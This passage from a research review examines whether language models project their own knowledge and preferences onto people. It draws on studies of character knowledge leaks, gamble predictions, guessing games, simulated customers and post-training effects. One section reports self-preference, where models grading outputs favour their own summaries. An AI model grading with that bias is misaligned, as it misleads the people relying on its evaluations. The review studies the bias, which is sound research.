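Telling a model what someone does not know helps, but often not enough. When Zhang added a sentence saying that the character did not speak the language, the average score fell by 33 points, yet six of the 11 open-weight models still scored between 39 and 69. Longer reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 5.5 and reduced Qwen3.8-27B's score for unheard speech from 73 to 18, but it made little difference to most other models. Longer reasoning slightly increased errors in Xu and colleagues' conversations. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports that recall-based prompting reduces leaks of knowledge about later events but cannot guarantee that a model has really forgotten anything.

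Zhang got better results by splitting the task in two. The model first listed what the character could perceive and understand, then answered from that list. This cut the average score by 65% and hardly affected the use of information the character was allowed to have. The method worked only when the list was correct, but GLM-4.7-Flash included the hidden fact in 91% of its lists for foreign speech.

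The most reliable remedy was to give the model only what the character could observe. Software replaced each hidden event with the part the character could see, such as "Alex appears to put something away." Across speech, actions and private messages, the open-weight models' average leak score fell from 61 points to 0, and the characters still used everything they were supposed to know. Zhang also tried deleting the hidden events entirely in four models. That stopped the leak too, but the characters mentioned what they could have noticed in only 32% of their replies, compared with 100% when the visible part remained.

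This remedy requires an accurate record of what each person can perceive. Games have such a record, but chatbots usually don't. The remedy also works only for facts the model gets from its input. Software can remove a Spanish sentence from the input, but it can't remove knowledge the model learned in training, such as how to subtract or who won an election.

Lee, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a user simulator, *KNOWSIM*, that keeps a separate record of what the simulated user understands. The record links the concepts in a topic and labels each one as unknown, a struggle, partly understood or well known. Fixed rules update the labels after every reply from the assistant. For example, a user cannot master a concept before the concepts it depends on, and too much new material at once slows learning.

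Yoonjoo Lee and colleagues checked the simulator against 705 conversations between real people and AI assistants. When people clearly did better with one assistant or teaching style than with another, the simulator ranked the same one higher in 73% to 74% of cases, against 50% by chance. The match was closest for novices, whose knowledge differs most from the model's. But a simulator can rank assistants correctly even if its simulated novices know too much. The language model that writes the user's messages still has all its own knowledge, and the only safeguard is an instruction not to mention concepts that the user has not learned.

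## What language models get wrong about how people choose and behave

A language model can wrongly predict what people will choose even when they have all the information it has. Suppose a woman can take $40 for certain or toss a coin to win $100 or nothing. The *expected value* of a gamble is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, so the toss has an expected value of $50. A model that calculates this may predict that she will toss the coin, but many people would take the $40.

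### Choices between gambles

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested such predictions on choices13k, a large collection of human choices between pairs of gambles. They used 9,831 of its problems, each answered by at least 15 people for a small bonus that depended on the result. In separate runs, they asked models which gamble a person would choose, what percentage of people would choose each, and which gamble "you" would choose. They meant the last question to simulate a human participant, but the prompt did not mention a human, so the answers are in effect the models' own choices.

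The models either answered immediately or reasoned step by step first. The table gives the correlation between their answers and the gamble with the higher expected value. For people's real choices, this correlation was 0.48.

| Model | Own choice, immediate | Prediction for a person, immediate | Own choice, after reasoning | Prediction for a person, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
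| Llama-3-70B | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

After reasoning, the three larger models predicted that people would follow expected value much more closely than people do. Their predictions correlated with people's real choices at 0.61 to 0.64. Always predicting the gamble with the higher expected value would have given a correlation of 0.48, so the models did better than that rule. When they answered immediately, they made a different mistake. GPT-4-Turbo seems to have weighed the probabilities properly on most problems and ignored them on the rest.

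In every row, a model's predictions for a person are very close to its own choices. Complete projection would produce this pattern, but a simpler explanation is that the prompts described the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received" and gave "you" the same goal. A model that took this literally would calculate the expected values in both cases and get the same answer. The real participants could earn more by choosing well, but they were free to prefer a guaranteed $40, and most economists would not call that preference irrational.

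Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of a monkey. After reasoning, its predictions for the monkey correlated at 0.63 with real people's choices, compared with 0.53 to 0.55 for its predictions for men and women of various ages. GPT-4o therefore adjusts its predictions to the kind of creature. Its predictions may reflect a theory that people are more rational than monkeys, or it may project less onto monkeys because they seem less like itself.

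### How models choose for themselves

Newer models' own choices also tend to follow expected value. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people versions of three pairs of gambles. They compared the choices with those of an ideal player who always takes the gamble with the higher expected value. Among the leading models, those built for reasoning had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with this player, and those built mainly for conversation had correlations below 0.5. The correlation for people was only 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people depart from expected value. None of the leading models closely resembled people, and the highest correlation was 0.42. Comparisons between versions of the same open-weight model suggested that training in mathematical reasoning accounted for most of the difference between the reasoning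 and conversational models.

Thinking before answering has a similar effect, reliably pushing models toward expected value, according to *Sparks of Rationality*. But models are not closer than people to the ideal on every kind of task. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger or more advanced models answer more like people on tasks about preferences, while on tasks about beliefs the advanced models are often rational. Dagaev and colleagues ran Colonel Blotto tournaments in which the best players were human.

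### A mistake that people also make

People also overestimate how rational others are, which Saxe attributed to a false theory of minds. Language models learned from what people wrote, so a model could have learned the same theory without generalizing from its own choices.

To test this reading, Liu and colleagues used an experiment by Alan Jern and colleagues (2017). People saw 47 choices between bags of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked one particular sweet. Someone who takes a bag containing only that sweet over a bag with several others probably likes it a lot, while someone who was offered only one bag has revealed nothing. People's rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with those of an ideal reasoner who assumes that others usually choose what they value most. When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, its rankings had a correlation of 0.97 with people's.

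GPT-4o therefore interprets choices much as people do, at least in this task. But we can learn little about gambles from this task, because a person can reliably choose what she likes best and still dislike risk. A more relevant 2006 study by David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich, which Liu and colleagues cite, found that people predicted others would be closer to neutral about risk than they were. When people avoided risk, for example, predictors expected them to avoid it less than they did.

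This human error shifts predictions away from what the predictors themselves would choose, so it is not projection. If a language model learned the same belief about people but maximised expected value in its own choices, its errors would shift towards those choices and look exactly like projection. The gamble results do not distinguish between these explanations. It would help to know how people predict the choices in choices13k, but Liu and colleagues had no such predictions to compare with the models'.

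### Guessing what others will guess

In *Strategizing with AI* (2025), Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues had five models play the guessing game 50 times in each of 16 scenarios taken from earlier experiments with people. The winning number was usually the one closest to half or two-thirds of the average. The models read a description of their hypothetical opponents, such as first-year economics students or people feeling angry, and chose a number.

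The models adjusted sensibly to these descriptions, choosing lower numbers against people who had scored well on a test of reflective thinking than against people who had scored badly. In the six scenarios with a published human average, 28 of the 30 model averages were below it. Alekseenko and colleagues concluded that models treat their opponents as more sophisticated than human players do. HSE University's news article about the study, *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, goes further, reporting that the models often play "too smart" and lose.

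However, a number below the human average may be a good choice. If the average is 36.7 and the fraction is two-thirds, the number to aim for is 24.5. The table compares the models with this target in the four scenarios that had 18 players and a known human average. (The other two scenarios had only two players. The lower number always wins in that case, so a low choice is right whatever the opponent does. No model's explanation recognised this.)

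| Described opponents | Fraction | Human average | Target | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students of various subjects | 1/2 | 27.1 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Students of various subjects | 2/3 | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students | 2/3 | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
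| Audience at game theory conferences | 2/3 | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

Eleven of the 20 model averages are below the target and nine are above. Llama 4 Maverick played numbers that were too low every time, as if its opponents were all experts, but GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini played too high in three of the four scenarios. The models played lower numbers than people did, but these figures do not support the general claim that models overestimate people and lose.

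The prompt is also a problem because it told each model that its opponents had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as it did, which is close to an instruction to project. A player who believes that everyone reasons exactly as she does has little reason to choose a number above zero.

Larger models in the Llama family tended to choose lower numbers. Against students of various subjects, with a fraction of two-thirds, the model with 8 billion parameters chose 42.5 on average, the one with 70 billion chose 34.1, and the one with 405 billion chose 17.7. We would expect this if each model assumes its opponents reason as deeply as it does. But a weak model may also choose a high number because it cannot work out a better one, whatever it believes about the other players.

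Other research has found models that reason less deeply than people. In *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, model players reasoned at most one step ahead, less than human players in earlier experiments. Few studies have matched models with real human play, but *BehaviorBench* (2026) uses records of people's games, which makes it possible to check whether the number a model chose would have won.

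### Simulated customers

Developers often test customer service chatbots on user simulators, which are language models that play the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people. The people and the simulators played customers in the same 165 tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order, with the same chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.2.

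The simulated customers were wordier and more polite than people. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. The simulated customers also volunteered more information. A real customer might open by asking for help with a return, while a simulated one gives her full name, email address, order number and date of purchase. UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, included 4.8 details such as order numbers per message, compared with 2.6 for people, although the people had read the same task descriptions.

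When a conversation went badly, some people complained that the chatbot was being ridiculous, whereas simulated customers tended to suggest another approach. GPT-4o changed its approach in 19% of messages, compared with 8% for people. These figures are only a rough measure of how customers react to errors, because they come from matching words and phrases in all the messages, not just those that followed a mistake by the chatbot.

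Such cooperative simulated customers make a chatbot look better than it is. The chatbot completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers, but it did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, completing 77.8% with the most favourable one. With the four models trained specially to imitate users or human conversation, it did worse than with humans. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complicated instructions. UserLM-8B, for example, sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

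The general-purpose simulators write much as a good assistant would. They may predict that customers write as they do, or their training as assistants may prevent them from writing differently. A model could correctly predict that real customers are curt and still write politely, just as some models give a character information that they can identify as unknown to the character. To separate these possibilities, researchers could have each model estimate the share of real customers' messages that are short or polite, then compare that estimate with the true share and with the model's own messages when it acts as an assistant. Zhou and colleagues made neither comparison.

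Asking a model to behave more realistically can make it less like a person overall. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a customer description based on their findings, some of its habits became more human, but its similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. People compared with one another scored 92.7.

The errors can also affect assistants trained with simulated users. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one assistant on conversations with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the results. Training with a model that was only told to play a user brought no clear benefit, and people preferred the trained assistant to the original 51% of the time. The figure rose to 58% when the simulator had itself been trained on real users' messages.

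Suh and colleagues' result may differ from the poor scores of the specially trained models in the customer service study because the tasks were different. In Suh and colleagues' study, users had open-ended conversations, such as asking for help with a story, and did not have to follow a detailed script. A simulator that has learned how people write may handle such conversations well but still be bad at following a script.

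### Do better assistants make worse simulators?

A more capable assistant does not reliably make a better simulator. Zhou and colleagues found that general ability correlated with more realistic behaviour only among OpenAI's GPT models, and they cite a 2025 study by Tarek Naous and colleagues in which better assistants did not make better simulators. Suh and colleagues found that using a larger role-playing model did not help, but enlarging the simulator that had learned from real users did.

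Part of the reason may be *post-training*, the stage that turns a base model into a useful assistant. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this stage with Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. A model reads a transcript up to the point where the participant responds, then assigns a probability to each possible response. Models that assign higher probabilities to the participants' actual responses count as more human-like.

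Base models did better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average drop was small (*d* = 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason). But in the Qwen family, the drop from training to follow instructions grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models became more human-like with each generation.

Post-trained models give more definite answers, which would lower their scores whenever people vary. Binz and colleagues conclude that this can't be the whole explanation, because a post-trained model's top answer also matches what people chose less often. They suspect that training for correct reasoning overwrites the human biases a base model has learned. The loss was largest in experiments on reasoning and on language, and at least the reasoning result fits this idea.

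Adding details about the participant, such as age, nationality and education, barely changed the scores (by a *d* of at most 0.02 in either direction). Training on human choices had a larger effect. Centaur, a model trained on an earlier and smaller collection of experiments, became more human-like by a *d* of 0.28 on tasks outside its training data. Whether post-training makes a model better or worse at predicting people therefore depends on what the training rewards.

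A model may get people's general tendencies right but still make people seem too alike. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, had models take part in nine experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order. The models usually reproduced the effects that researchers had found in people, but not the variety of people's answers. Projection might contribute to this, since a model that based everyone's answers on its own would make them similar, but relying on a stereotype would have the same effect.

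### Self-preference

When language models grade answers, they tend to favour their own outputs, or outputs they take to be their own. This bias, called *self-preference*, is easy to confuse with projection. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that models such as GPT-4 tended to rate their own summaries of news articles above summaries by other models or by people. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing, the models favoured it more strongly.

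A model that overrates its own summary has misjudged a text. It projects only if it also predicts that other readers will share its preference. Suppose a model gives its own summary 8 out of 10 and a rival's 6, while human readers give both 7. If it predicts that readers will give 7.5 and 6.5, its prediction includes half of its own two-point preference, so the projection weight is 0.5. If it predicts 7 for both, it prefers its own summary but does not project.

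In practice, the two are hard to separate when a model stands in for human raters. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the chatbot after conversations that people had also rated. GPT-5.1 overestimated people's ratings of how human-like the chatbot was by 55% of the scale's length. Its ratings may have been biased toward the style of GPT-5.2, a closely related model, or it may have used its own judgment that the messages were natural as its estimate of the customers' judgment. Zhou and colleagues report that other models generally made similar errors, so bias toward a related model is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A general tendency to give high ratings could also produce this pattern.

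### Applying the test for projection

If a model is projecting, its errors about people should lean toward its own answers, differ between models as those answers differ, and shift when someone changes those answers. The gamble results come closest to meeting these conditions. After reasoning step by step, the larger models' errors lean toward their own choices. The models that follow expected value most closely also predict most strongly that people will follow it, and step-by-step reasoning increases both tendencies.

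But each part of this evidence has another explanation. A larger model is better at arithmetic, so it will calculate expected values more accurately whether the question is about its own choice or someone else's. The instruction to reason affects the prediction directly, not just through the model's own choice. And all the prompts gave the chooser the goal of making the most money.

None of the other studies passes the whole test, because none separates a model's own answer from its prediction. In the guessing game, one number reflects both how far a model can reason and what it predicts its opponents will do. In Psych-201, the model continues a participant's transcript, so its probabilities serve as both its own choice and its prediction. Binz and colleagues showed that post-training makes these probabilities less human, but not that it moves predictions about people toward what the model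 would choose itself. The simulated customers resemble assistants, but nobody compared each one with how the same model behaves as an assistant.

In the missing experiment, researchers could train one copy of a model to prefer safe options and another to prefer risky ones, so that the copies' own choices move away from expected value. They would then ask both copies what people choose in new problems, without saying that the people want to make as much money as possible. If the model has only learned a theory that people follow expected value, both copies should still predict that. If it projects its own preferences onto people, the copy trained to prefer safe options should predict more cautious choices than the other copy does.

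Suppose the cautious copy chooses the coin toss over the $40 in 10% of trials and the bold copy does so in 90%. If the cautious copy predicts that 46% of people would toss the coin and the bold copy predicts 70%, their predictions differ by 24 points and their own choices by 80, so the projection weight is 24/80, or 0.3. As in the proposed experiment on gifts to strangers, an additional copy should be trained on the same examples, described as another program's choices.

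An easier first step would be to test the pairs of models that Ge and colleagues compared. The models in each pair share a base model but differ in mathematical training, and they make different choices. Nobody seems to have asked them to predict the choices of the 360 people who faced the same gambles.
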